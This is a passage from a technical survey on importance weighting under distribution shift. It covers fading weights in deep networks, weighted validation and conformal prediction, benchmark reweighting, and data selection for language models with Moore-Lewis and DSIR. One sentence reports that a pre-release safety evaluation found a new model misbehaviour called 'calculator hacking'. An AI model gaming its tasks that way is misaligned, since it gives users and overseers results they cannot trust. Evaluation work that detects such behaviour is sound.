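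The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases, the predictions of the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs. Weights also had little final effect when 5% of the cat and dog labels were wrong, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

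Some common training techniques preserved part of the effect:

- **L2 regularization** penalizes large parameters and so stops the scores from growing without limit. Some effect of the weights remained.
- **Dropout** switches off random units during training but does not penalize large parameters. The weights faded much as they did without it.
- **Batch normalization** rescales values inside the network. A residual network with it still showed an effect after 1,000 epochs, and the effect vanished without it. Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

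*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, also found that L2 regularization restored some of the effect of importance weighting and dropout did not, but only when the training classes were balanced.

L2 regularization is an awkward remedy because the size of the correction then depends on the penalty as well as the shift. In the two-point example, adding a penalty of λ(a² + b²) gives a threshold of −0.48 for λ = 0.1, −0.31 for λ = 0.01 and −0.22 for λ = 0.001, even though the importance weights are the same in all three cases. Neither the source nor the target indicates which penalty is right.

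All these experiments used class weights, which depend on the label and would correct for label shift. They did not test a shift in the inputs, so applying their results to weights w(x) that depend on the input is an inference. The mechanism supports this inference because it works the same way wherever the weights come from.

Discarding examples, unlike giving them small weights, can move the maximum-margin boundary because it changes which points remain. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. In the earlier example with young and old people, keeping only 50 of the 800 young people could therefore have a lasting effect on a network that fits its data, while including each old person 16 times would not.

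### How general the fading is

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that the effect of the weights fades whichever weights a developer chooses, as long as they lie between 1/M and M for some constant M. For linear classifiers on separable data, the direction of the parameters approaches the maximum-margin solution at a rate of 1/log t, and the weights affect only the constant in front of this rate. Training converges faster if the largest weights are on the examples closest to the boundary, which are not necessarily the most common ones in the target.

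Xu and colleagues studied neural networks that minimize the weighted loss plus a penalty on the parameters. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the network's margin approaches the largest possible margin, whatever the importance weights are. This result requires a network without bias terms and with activation functions such as ReLU, which passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero.

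They also identified two situations in which weights still matter. If a linear model cannot separate all the examples, the weights permanently affect the solution on the part of the data that it cannot separate. And if training stops after a limited number of steps, the weights affect the margins that the network has reached by then. Their bound on the target error of a network shows why this can help. For any margin level γ, the bound is roughly

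(1/n) · Σ w(x_i) · [1 if example i has a margin below γ, otherwise 0] + K · √E_S[w(x)²] / (γ · √n),

where w(x) is the true density ratio and K depends on the network's depth and the size of the inputs. Training with weights close to w(x) pushes the boundary away from examples that are common in the target. These examples then have wide margins and drop out of the first sum. The second term contains the average squared weight, so a large shift still loosens the bound. The result is only an upper limit on the error, and the accompanying experiments used artificial two-dimensional data and a network with five hidden units.

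*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the negative results on this fading to schemes that change the weights during training, for instance by repeatedly raising the weights of groups with high losses. (ERM is empirical risk minimization, or unweighted training.) The main condition is that each example's weight approaches some positive limit.

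The argument is easiest to follow for linear regression with more parameters than examples, where many parameter settings fit the data exactly. Each gradient step under squared loss adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the importance weights change only how much each input contributes. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one of the settings that gradient descent can reach from a given starting point fits every label. Weighted and unweighted training from that point therefore end at the same solution.

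For wide networks under squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that the final predictions with and without reweighting differ by at most order (width)^(−1/4), so making the network 16 times wider halves the bound. A small L2 penalty changes little, because if the regularized network still reaches a training error below ε, its predictions stay within order √ε of those from unweighted training, plus the width term. A penalty strong enough to make the weights change the predictions much must therefore noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

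These theorems describe networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models throughout training, and real networks may learn features in ways this approximation misses. The theorems also assume very long training. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but they cite benchmark studies in which reweighting methods did not significantly improve results on real shifts even with early stopping. They suggest collecting more data or starting from a better pretrained network, since in their analysis the final solution depends on the training examples and the starting point.

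### Losses with heavier tails

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the exponential tail of the loss. They replace it with a polynomial tail, so that for large values of z = y · f(x) the loss falls roughly as 1/z^α. Multiplying this loss by a weight w is equivalent to dividing z by w^(1/α). The weight therefore rescales z, which still matters however large z becomes, whereas with the exponential loss it shifts z by a constant that becomes negligible as z grows.

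The cube root weakens the correction in the two-point example with α = 1, where the ratio of the two scores' sizes approaches 16^(1/3), or about 2.5, and the threshold settles at −0.43. Wang and colleagues analysed a linear classifier for two clusters of points, with τ times as many training examples from one cluster as from the other and a balanced target. The standard weight for the rarer class is τ, but their guarantee of low error requires a weight of about τ³. With that weight, and under suitable conditions on the number of examples and inputs, the error approaches zero, whereas the maximum-margin classifier's error is at least one in eight if the imbalance is severe.

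They tested the loss on two image tasks with balanced test sets. The first was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many training images of cats as of dogs. The second was to tell blond from dark hair in a small subset of the celebrity photographs in CelebA, where the four combinations of hair colour and gender each had between 33 and 1,446 training images. The table gives average test accuracy in percent over ten runs. "Stronger weights" are the standard weights raised to the power 1.5 for the first task and 2 for the second.

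| Training | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, polynomial | Hair colour, cross-entropy | Hair colour, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 60.5 | 56.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| Standard weights | 57.8 | 60.4 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| Stronger weights | 57.4 | 63.0 | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| Standard weights, early stopping | 62.5 | 63.4 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Stronger weights, early stopping | 61.2 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 85.9 |

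Weights consistently improved accuracy with the polynomial loss but not with fully trained cross-entropy. The practical advantage is less clear, because on cats and dogs the polynomial loss with standard weights only matched unweighted cross-entropy. On hair colour, weighted cross-entropy with early stopping did better than any fully trained network in the table. The table includes no unweighted network with early stopping, so it does not show how much of that gain came from the weights.

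After more tuning, the polynomial loss reached 82.4% accuracy on the hair colour task, about the same as cross-entropy on a training set cut down to equal group sizes (82.3%). On the worst group, the polynomial loss reached 53.3%, compared with 72.1% for cross-entropy on the smaller training set, though the latter figure had a standard error of 8.6 points. Both tasks used known class or group shares. With estimated density ratios, raising the weights to a power would also magnify the estimation errors.

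### Estimating weights during training

Even if the weights keep their effect, estimating them for images is difficult. Features from a trained classifier would make the estimation easier, but training that classifier properly requires the weights. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) calls this a circular dependency. Its method, dynamic importance weighting, alternates between estimating the weights and training the classifier. Like generalized importance weighting, it estimates weights for inputs and labels together, so it needs a small labelled validation set from the target. It takes four steps for each small batch.

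1. Pass source and validation examples through the current network.
2. Compute the loss on each example.
3. Use kernel mean matching to find weights that make the distribution of source losses resemble the distribution of validation losses.
4. Hold these weights fixed and update the network on the weighted source losses.

A similar method in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) also holds the weights fixed while updating the classifier, because training could otherwise reduce the loss to zero by setting every weight to zero. Another version of dynamic importance weighting matches the network's internal features instead of its losses. This version can ignore the labels if p(y|x) is the same in source and target and the features preserve the information that determines the density ratio.

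Most of the evidence comes from experiments with wrong labels. The table gives test accuracy in percent when 40% of the source labels are wrong.

| Dataset | Weights from raw images | Weights from the losses of a fixed network | Dynamic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 10 classes) | 80.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 10.6 | 47.4 | 53.7 |

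These large gains are consistent with the results on fading. A mislabelled example rarely occurs in the target, so its correct weight is close to zero, and giving it that weight almost removes it from the training set. The theorems by Xu and colleagues and by Zhai and colleagues exclude zero weights. Under covariate shift with common support, most source examples keep a positive weight, so the theorems apply more directly.

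Fang and colleagues also tested imbalanced classes, where the correct weights are positive. When two of the ten clothing classes had a hundredth as many examples as the others, accuracy was 83.5% without weights, 84.0% with dynamic weights and 83.3% with the true weights. The standard deviations were between one and two percentage points, so even the true weights made no visible difference, as expected if the effect of weighting fades during training.

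The same group published a faster version in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They observe that the network changes after every batch, so solving the matching problem exactly each time wastes effort. They instead take a single gradient step from each example's previous weight, and they allow other objectives, including those of KLIEP and least-squares fitting. The new method cut the time per epoch by 20% to 75% on the smaller datasets and by over 95% on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes.

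With 40% of the ImageNet labels wrong, the KLIEP version reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 57.7% without weights. The original method was too slow to finish training on ImageNet. The KLIEP version also needs fewer target labels. With only ten validation images on CIFAR-10, it reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 61.0% for the original. But its experiments again cover wrong labels and imbalanced classes, so neither paper provides direct evidence about a shift in the inputs alone.

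### Training for about one pass

Developers of large language models often train on most of their text only about once, so the argument that the effect of the weights fades does not directly apply. During a single pass over independently drawn examples, the model does not depend on the next example because it has not yet trained on it. The importance-weighting identity then implies that each step with exact weights follows the gradient of the target risk on average. This no longer holds in later passes, because the model already depends on the examples it sees.

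Weights had a strong effect in Byrd and Lipton's early epochs, which is consistent with this reasoning. But their networks were small by current standards and they varied class weights, so the evidence for large models is indirect. The next word in a text is also often uncertain, which keeps the loss on new text well above zero. Xu and colleagues' result for data that a linear model cannot separate suggests that weights should have a lasting effect in this case, although they did not prove this for language models.

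The effect of importance weights will probably fade if a developer fine-tunes a model for many epochs on a few thousand weighted examples, unless training stops early or regularization keeps the model from fitting every example.

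## Choosing and evaluating models under covariate shift

A developer can train a well-specified model without weights but still needs them to estimate its error in the target. In the two-group example, the first classifier would have an error of 14% on held-out source data and 26% in the target even if it were the best possible classifier for the recorded inputs. The same bias affects every choice based on validation error, such as the strength of a penalty.

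### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, adapted cross-validation to covariate shift by weighting the held-out losses.

1. Split the source examples at random into k parts, often ten.
2. For each part, train the candidate on the other k − 1 parts, with or without weights.
3. Multiply the loss on each held-out example by w(x), and average these products within the part.
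4. Average over the k parts to get the candidate's score.
5. Repeat for every candidate and choose the one with the lowest score.

When each part contains a single example, a short proof shows that the score is almost unbiased. Let f_j be the model trained without example j. Since f_j does not depend on that example, the importance-weighting identity applies as it would to a model fixed in advance, and the expected value of w(x_j) · ℓ(f_j(x_j), y_j) is the target risk of f_j. Averaging over possible training sets gives the expected target risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. Every term in the score has this expected value, so the score does too. The only bias comes from training on n − 1 examples instead of n, and it is usually larger with ten parts, where each model trains on 90% of the data. The proof works for any loss and training method, but it assumes exact weights.

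Sugiyama and colleagues first tested the method on a straight line fitted to a curve, with the same pair of normal distributions as in KLIEP's illustration. They trained with flattened weights, w(x)^γ, and used cross-validation to choose γ from 0, 0.1, …, 1. Their second test was a classification problem with two inputs. The table gives average target errors over 1,000 runs.

| How γ was chosen | Regression (squared error) | Classification (error rate) |
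|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-validation | 0.356 | 13.2% |
| Importance-weighted cross-validation | 0.077 | 10.8% |
| Lowest actual target error | 0.069 | 9.0% |

Noise contributes 0.0625 to the regression errors, so weighted validation removed about 95% of the avoidable error that ordinary validation left. Estimating the two densities instead of using the true ones increased the errors only slightly.

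The gains were much smaller on real data. Sugiyama and colleagues used 14 datasets from five people whose brain signals controlled a computer. They trained the classifier on 280 examples from one session and tested it on a later one, when the signals had changed. Unlabelled examples from the first half of the later session served as the target inputs, and the second half was the test set. Weighted training with γ chosen by weighted validation had a lower error than unweighted training on five datasets, a higher error on one and the same error on eight. It did better than weighted training with γ chosen by ordinary validation on three datasets and was never worse. The average error was 19.6% for unweighted training. For weighted training, it was 19.1% with γ chosen by ordinary validation, 18.9% with γ chosen by weighted validation and 18.2% with the best γ. Most of the improvement therefore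 came from allowing weighted training, not from using weighted validation to choose γ. The test sets were small, with at most 126 examples each.

### How the score's variance leads to bad choices

Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge that an almost unbiased score can still select models badly because of its variance. In their regression example, the 150 source examples have an effective sample size of only about 10.

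In the earlier population, old people make up 1% of the source and 20% of the target, so their weight is 20. One classifier again errs on 10% of the young and 30% of the old, for a target error of 14%. A second errs on 12% of each group, so its target error is 12%. With 1,000 validation examples, about ten of them old, each error on an old person adds two percentage points to a classifier's estimated target error. The second classifier's estimate is expected to be two points lower, but if the two classifiers err independently, the standard deviation of the difference is 3.9 points. Weighted validation therefore chooses the first classifier, which is worse on the target, about 30% of the time. Unweighted validation chooses it about 90% of the time because its source error is lower.

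The risk grows with the number of candidates. A classifier that errs on 30% of old people has a 2.8% chance of making no errors on ten of them, and its score is then about 8% instead of 14%. Among 50 such candidates with independent errors, there is a 76% chance that at least one makes no errors on the ten. Models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the problem. But the selected model's score is still likely to be too low, so a developer needs separate data to estimate its error.

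### Deep embedded validation

The variance is especially high for images, whose source and target distributions may hardly overlap. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed deep embedded validation for networks that train on labelled source images and unlabelled target images. The method estimates the density ratio from each network's features instead of the raw images. Adaptation usually brings the source and target feature distributions closer, so the weights vary less. A small classifier is trained to separate source features from target features, and it then provides the ratio for source examples that neither it nor the network was trained on.

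The method also uses a control variate, a quantity with a known mean that varies together with the estimate. The weights themselves serve this purpose, because they average 1 over the source. With w_i as the weight of validation example i and ℓ_i as its loss, the score is

(1/n) · Σ w_i ℓ_i + η · [(1/n) · Σ w_i − 1], where η = −Cov(wℓ, w) / Var(w).

In the last example, η is about −0.31 for the first classifier. If the validation sample contains 13 old people instead of ten, and the error rates within the groups are exactly 10% and 30%, the weighted error is 15.8% and the average weight is 1.058. The correction is −0.31 × 0.058, or −1.8 points, which brings the estimate back to 14.0%. Over repeated samples, the control variate reduces the standard error from 3.5 to 3.0 points, a slightly larger reduction than normalizing the weights gives. The control variate can't correct for chance variation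 in how many of the sampled old people the classifier gets wrong.

You et al. used the score to choose learning rates and other settings for existing adaptation methods. The table gives the target accuracy, in percent, of the network that each criterion selected. In this comparison, weighted validation used fixed features from a pretrained network.

| Task | Source error | Weighted validation | Deep embedded validation | Target labels |
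|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated images to photographs | 66.4 | 54.7 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Office objects, average of six tasks | 82.6 | 83.7 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| Digits, average of three tasks | 85.2 | Not tested | 94.2 | 94.5 |

On the first task, weighted validation chose a network almost 12 points worse than the one chosen by source error. You et al. attribute this to unstable weights. Deep embedded validation reached 70.2% without the control variate, so most of its advantage came from the adapted features.

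Kaichao You and colleagues call the score unbiased, but this requires features and labels to be related in the same way in the source and the target. Johansson and colleagues showed that a learned representation can break this condition. A network that has aligned the wrong source and target images with each other may then get an excellent score.

Deep embedded validation did poorly in a much larger comparison. For *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) saved a million versions of networks from ten adaptation algorithms, with 100 random settings per algorithm and task. They measured how well each score ranked the networks by target accuracy, using a rank correlation that gives more weight to the top of the ranking and equals 100 for a perfect ranking. On 18 tasks with office and household objects, this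 correlation averaged 86.7 for source validation accuracy and −3.0, 30.1 or −9.5 for deep embedded validation, depending on which layer of the network supplied the features.

One cause is that the score is unbounded, as *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) had already noted. Suppose the estimated weights are all close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.1 with a loss whose standard deviation is 1. Then η is about −5 minus the average loss, and the score is 2.5 above the average loss. With a correlation of −0.1, it would be 2.5 below. Exact weights would not cause this, because they average 1 whenever they are nearly constant.

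Musgrave and colleagues omit the minus sign from their published formula for η. If their code also omits it, the correction moved scores in the wrong direction and their comparison understates the original method's performance. Their own variant divides the weights by the largest one, then adds a constant so that they average 1. This raised the correlation to about 80, but it also makes the control-variate term zero and keeps every weight below 2, so the variant is close to plain source validation.

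Source accuracy isn't always a safe choice either. On a dataset with larger differences between domains, it often ranked the unadapted network first. Even with the best selection score for each algorithm, the selected networks were about 2 to 6 points less accurate than those selected with target labels.

### Weighted conformal prediction

A developer may also want to know how far off a single prediction could be. Conformal prediction gives an interval that contains the true label with at least a chosen probability, 1 − α, even if the model is inaccurate. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, fits a model f on one part of the data and computes the errors |y_i − f(x_i)| on n other examples, the calibration set. The interval for a new input x is f(x) ± q, where q is the 1 − α quantile of the n errors together with one infinite value, which stands for the unknown error on the new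 example. If all the examples come from the same distribution, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors, so it is at most q with probability at least 1 − α.

Under covariate shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, imagine seeing the n + 1 examples without knowing which one came from the target. The probability that it was a given example is proportional to that example's density ratio. They therefore give calibration error i the probability

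w(x_i) / [Σ w(x_j) + w(x)],

and the infinite value the probability w(x) / [Σ w(x_j) + w(x)], and take q as the 1 − α quantile of this weighted distribution. With exact weights, the interval contains the label with a probability of at least 1 − α. The weights need to be correct only up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels.

Suppose the nine calibration errors are 1, 2, …, 9, and the developer wants 80% intervals. The six examples with the smallest errors each have a weight of 0.5, and the three with errors of 7, 8 and 9 each have a weight of 2, so the weights add up to 9.

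| New input | Probability of the infinite value | Probability of an error of 9 or less | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 10% | 90% | 8 |
| Weight 0.5 | 5% | 95% | 9 |
| Weight 2 | 18% | 82% | 9 |
| Weight 3 | 25% | 75% | Infinite |

In the last row, the finite errors have a total probability of only 75%, so no finite interval can reach 80%. In general, the interval is infinite whenever

w(x) > [α / (1 − α)] · Σ w(x_j).

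With 1,000 calibration examples whose weights average 1, a 90% interval is infinite for any input with a weight above 111. The coverage guarantee still holds, but only because the interval contains every possible label. If a calibration example has a very large weight, its error alone can determine q for most new inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues note that without further conditions on the weights, coverage has no useful upper limit, so the intervals may be much wider than necessary.

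Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five inputs and an artificial shift in two of them. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% with it. Under the shift, exact weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and weights estimated by logistic regression or random forests raised it to 91.0%. Weighting also made coverage vary more between splits, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size. The random forests sometimes gave an input a 100% probability of coming from the target, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers capped the probabilities at 99%. The test favoured logistic regression because the artificial shift had exactly the form it assumes.

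*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that correct coverage requires both the covariate shift assumption and an accurate density ratio. The guarantee also holds only on average over target inputs, so an 80% interval could cover 90% of one group and 40% of a smaller one.

### Models trained on surrogate labels

Developers now train many models on cheap surrogate labels, such as a language model's verdicts, although they care about a more expensive standard, such as human judgement. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, estimate how well such a model would do in a target population from a small source sample with gold-standard labels, a larger one with surrogate labels and an unlabelled target sample. The two source samples may differ from the target in different ways, so each needs its own density ratio.

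Let m_S(x) be the probability of a positive surrogate label and m_Y(x) that of a positive gold-standard label. If the model predicts positive when m_S(x) is at least c, its true positive rate in the target is

E_T[m_Y(x) · (1 if m_S(x) ≥ c, otherwise 0)] / E_T[m_Y(x)].

A plug-in estimate replaces m_Y and m_S with fitted models. Shi and colleagues add two corrections. One weights the errors of the fitted m_Y on the gold-standard sample, as in doubly robust estimation. The other weights the errors of the fitted m_S on the surrogate sample, but only for examples near the threshold c, where a small error can change the prediction. In simulations with estimated density ratios, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 10% to 30% of the time with the plug-in method and 93% to 96% of the time with the corrected method.

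Shi and colleagues also applied the method to Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. They used human preferences from an early period as the gold standard and language-model judgements from a middle period as surrogate labels, and the target was a later period. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The corrected estimate was 0.848, with a 95% interval from 0.814 to 0.881. On the later human preferences, which had been withheld, two fitted versions of the model had AUCs of 0.810 and 0.812, just below the interval. The plug-in estimate, about 0.797, was closer to these values. This comparison is not a strict test, because the method estimates the AUC of the ideal m_S, not of a fitted version.

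The corrections did better on census data with deliberately shifted ages. The task was to predict whether income exceeds $50,000, and the surrogate labels came from Gemini 3.5 Flash. With about 1,000 labelled examples in total, the corrected estimate of the AUC was 0.866 and the plug-in estimate was 0.707, compared with a revealed AUC of 0.855.

### Reweighting benchmarks towards real use

A language model benchmark is also a source sample, and its mix of questions rarely matches what users ask. Suppose half of a benchmark is mathematics and half is writing. One model scores 90% on mathematics and 60% on writing, and another scores 75% and 70%. The first has the higher benchmark average, 75% to 72.5%. If only 10% of real requests are mathematical and the rest are writing, the importance weights are 0.2 for mathematics and 1.8 for writing, and the second model leads by 70.5% to 63%.

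Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, derive a score of this kind for cases where only some benchmark items have reliable labels. They weight each item by how common its category is in deployment relative to the benchmark. They also use easily obtained signals available for every item, such as another model's ratings, as control variates, so bias in the ratings does not bias the score. Their experiments on eight benchmarks tested accuracy within categories but not the deployment-weighted score. That score also assumes that users' requests in a category are as hard as the benchmark's items, which may not be true when those items are public exam questions.

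*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmarks publish deployment-weighted scores for a few standard settings. The main obstacle is that the weights require usage data, which the companies running the models have but outside evaluators usually lack.

Weighting can change model rankings considerably. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) shrinks a large test of money-laundering detection by keeping every illicit case and only a sample of the legitimate ones, then weights each case by the inverse of its selection probability. Selection depends on the label, but the weights are still valid because the selection probabilities are known, as in Horvitz and Thompson's estimator. On one dataset, where 0.12% of cases in the full test are illicit, GPT-OSS-20B flagged nearly every case. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 49.9% on the compact test without weights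 and 0.2457% with them, slightly below the 0.2460% for flagging every case. Weighting also changed which model scored best. The rank correlation between weighted and unweighted scores, where 1 means the same order, was 0.64 on this dataset and 0.94 on another.

Results from live tests can help set the weights. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) compares the scores that a small language model gives each example before and after privacy-preserving training on users' data. It uses a formula to turn the two scores into a weight between 0.01 and 2, and chooses the formula's parameters so that the weighted offline results predict metrics from earlier live tests. Because there are only a few live metrics to fit, the weights could easily match past tests better than future ones.

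A developer evaluating a model's safety can avoid importance weights by sampling real conversations directly, if it has access to them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes the openings of past production conversations, has a new model continue them and measures how often it misbehaves. Before GPT-5.1's release, an automated audit of this kind would have found "calculator hacking", a new form of misbehaviour that appeared with that model. Past users' requests can still differ from future ones, which causes forecasting error, though using the most recent traffic appeared to reduce it. But for GPT-5.4 Thinking, much of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, especially in the categories with the largest errors. Weighting the conversations would not correct this error, because the same opening can lead to different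 behaviour in the two environments.

*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves that a developer can reliably measure a model's performance without new samples from the target distribution only if a relatively small set of inputs accounts for most of that distribution. This is the case, for example, when a few common questions make up most of the traffic.

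## Selecting language model training data by importance resampling

A developer who wants a language model for biomedical text may have a few million words of suitable examples, too few to train on, and a web crawl of trillions of words. The developer therefore looks for the part of the crawl that resembles the examples. The crawl, or raw pool, is the source, and the examples are a sample from the target. The developer selects a subset of the crawl instead of weighting the loss, because weighting would use most of the computation on documents with weights close to zero.

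### The cross-entropy difference

Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, wanted text for the language models inside translation systems. They train one model on target text and another on a random sample of the raw pool. The cross-entropy of a sentence under a model is the average of −log p per word, so it is low for text to which the model gives a high probability. For a sentence x of L words, their score is

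H_T(x) − H_S(x) = −(1/L) · log p_T(x) + (1/L) · log p_S(x) = −(1/L) · log w(x).

The score is therefore the negative of the log density ratio, divided by sentence length. They keep every sentence that scores below a threshold, which they set by checking how well the resulting model predicts held-out target text.

Dividing the log density ratio by sentence length was essential, as selecting by the undivided ratio was not significantly better than choosing at random. If each word of an off-topic sentence is half as probable under the target model as under the raw one, the density ratio is 1/32 for a five-word sentence and about one in a million for a twenty-word sentence, so the undivided ratio favors short sentences whatever they contain. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the log ratio had a correlation of −0.92 with length, compared with 0.04 after dividing by length.

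Moore and Lewis used 48 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) of European Parliament proceedings as the target and 3.4 billion tokens of newswire text as the pool. The table shows perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) on new proceedings, so lower is better.

| Selection rule | Share of the pool at the best threshold | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 135 |
| Cross-entropy under the target model alone | 36% | 124 |
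| Klakow's rule | 21% | 111 |
| Cross-entropy difference | Under 7% | 101 |

Dietrich Klakow's rule, from 2000, is to remove a sentence from the pool and measure how much the word frequencies of the remaining text differ from those of the target. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) still treated Moore and Lewis's 2010 score as the standard method.

### How DSIR works

Xie, Santurkar and colleagues replaced the threshold with random sampling in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (2023). Their method, DSIR, has four steps.

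1. Reduce each document to counts. List its words and its pairs of neighbouring words, and use a hash function to assign each entry to one of 10,000 buckets. "Alice is eating" has five entries: three words and two pairs. Unrelated entries sometimes land in the same bucket.
2. Count how often each bucket j occurs in the target sample and in a sample of the raw pool, which gives the shares t_j and s_j.
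3. Compute each document's weight, w = Π (t_j / s_j)^(z_j), where z_j is the number of its entries in bucket j. This treats the entries as independent draws.
4. For each document, draw a random number u between 0 and 1, add −log(−log u) to log w, and keep the k documents with the highest totals.

The added term, called Gumbel noise, makes the last step equivalent to drawing k documents one at a time, each time with probabilities proportional to the weights of the documents that remain. Each document needs only its own weight and random number, so the work is easy to split between processors. Xie and colleagues selected 100 million documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, in 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 cores.

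Text has no separate label, since a language model predicts each word from the words before it. If the weights depended on the whole document, the importance-weighting identity would require only common support. DSIR's weights depend only on the counts, so the identity also requires documents with the same counts to have the same distribution in the pool and the target. This is the covariate shift assumption, with the counts as the input and the rest of the text as the label.

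### Three documents

Suppose the target is legal text and the only features are single words. Legal words make up 10% of the pool and 20% of the target, sports words make up 20% of the pool and 10% of the target, and other words make up 70% of both. Each legal word then multiplies a document's weight by 2, each sports word multiplies it by 0.5, and other words leave it unchanged.

| Document (ten words) | Weight | Log weight | Gumbel noise in one draw | Total | Chance of being among two selected |
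|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: four legal words | 16 | 2.77 | 0.10 | 2.87 | 97% |
| B: three legal words | 8 | 2.08 | −0.50 | 1.58 | 90% |
| C: one legal, one sports word | 1 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 13% |

In this draw, DSIR selects A and C, whereas a rule that takes the two highest weights would always select A and B. If DSIR selected only one document, A, B and C would have chances of 64%, 32% and 4%, in proportion to their weights. When it selects two, C makes up 6.5% of the selected text on average, because no document can be selected twice. Sampling without replacement therefore approaches the target mix only if the pool is much larger than the selection.

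### What resampling does to diversity

Xie and colleagues use coin flips to show how resampling differs from selecting the top-scoring examples. The pool is 90% heads, and the goal is to choose ten flips that look like a fair coin's. Tails have the higher weight, so taking the ten highest weights gives ten tails. On average, resampling from 100 raw flips came within six percentage points of an even split, and resampling from 500 gave an even split. With text, the documents most typical of the target score highest, so a selection of only these lacks the target's variety.

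In long documents, however, the noise has less effect than this example suggests. Xie and colleagues split the Pile into chunks of 128 words, each with 255 entries. If the log ratios of two chunks' entries differ by 0.05 on average, the chunks' log weights differ by almost 13 and their weights by a factor of over 300,000. Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3, so it will hardly ever reverse the order of two such chunks. Much of the gap between their weights arises only because the method treats the entries as independent.

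A developer can multiply the noise by a constant, called the temperature, to get more variety. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, reports that every selection method it tested was sensitive to this setting. At a very high or very low temperature, a method could do worse than random selection.

### DSIR's own experiments

Xie and colleagues tested DSIR in two settings. In the first, the target was the unlabelled inputs of one of eight classification tasks. They continued training RoBERTa, an existing language model, on 25 million selected examples and then fine-tuned it on that task. In the second, the target was Wikipedia and books. They trained a model from scratch and fine-tuned it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The noisy classifier, the filter used for GPT-3, separates target text from raw text and adds random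 noise to its threshold.

| Selection | Eight tasks, average F1 | GLUE, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.58 | 80.25 |
| Noisy classifier | 82.88 | 79.85 |
| Classifier, highest scores | 83.65 | 81.47 |
| Sources chosen by experts | 83.46 | Not tested |
| DSIR | 83.76 | 82.30 |
| DSIR, highest weights | Not tested | 81.38 |

DSIR matched expert data selection without manual work, but across the eight tasks it scored only 0.1 points higher than simply taking the examples the classifier ranked highest. On GLUE, resampling scored 0.9 points higher than taking the examples with the highest weights. Nearly all of that gap comes from two of the eight GLUE tasks, the same two where DSIR's results varied most between runs. The choice of target mattered more than the choice of method, since pairing each task with the least suitable of the eight selected datasets lowered F1 by 6% on average.

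They also proposed KL reduction, a way to judge a dataset without training on it. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the raw pool minus the divergence from the target to the selected data, both computed on the bucket frequencies. Across eight selection methods, its correlation with average F1 was 0.82. With only eight points, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.97.

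### Missing text, crude features and small targets

A selection method can only choose text that is already in the pool. Xie and colleagues argue that a huge web corpus should cover the target in the space of bucket counts, and this seems right at the level of words. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that four web corpora each contained nearly the whole vocabulary of the benchmarks examined. But a pool can contain every word of a mathematical proof without containing any proofs, so common support in the bucket counts doesn't guarantee that the pool contains the kind of text found in the target.

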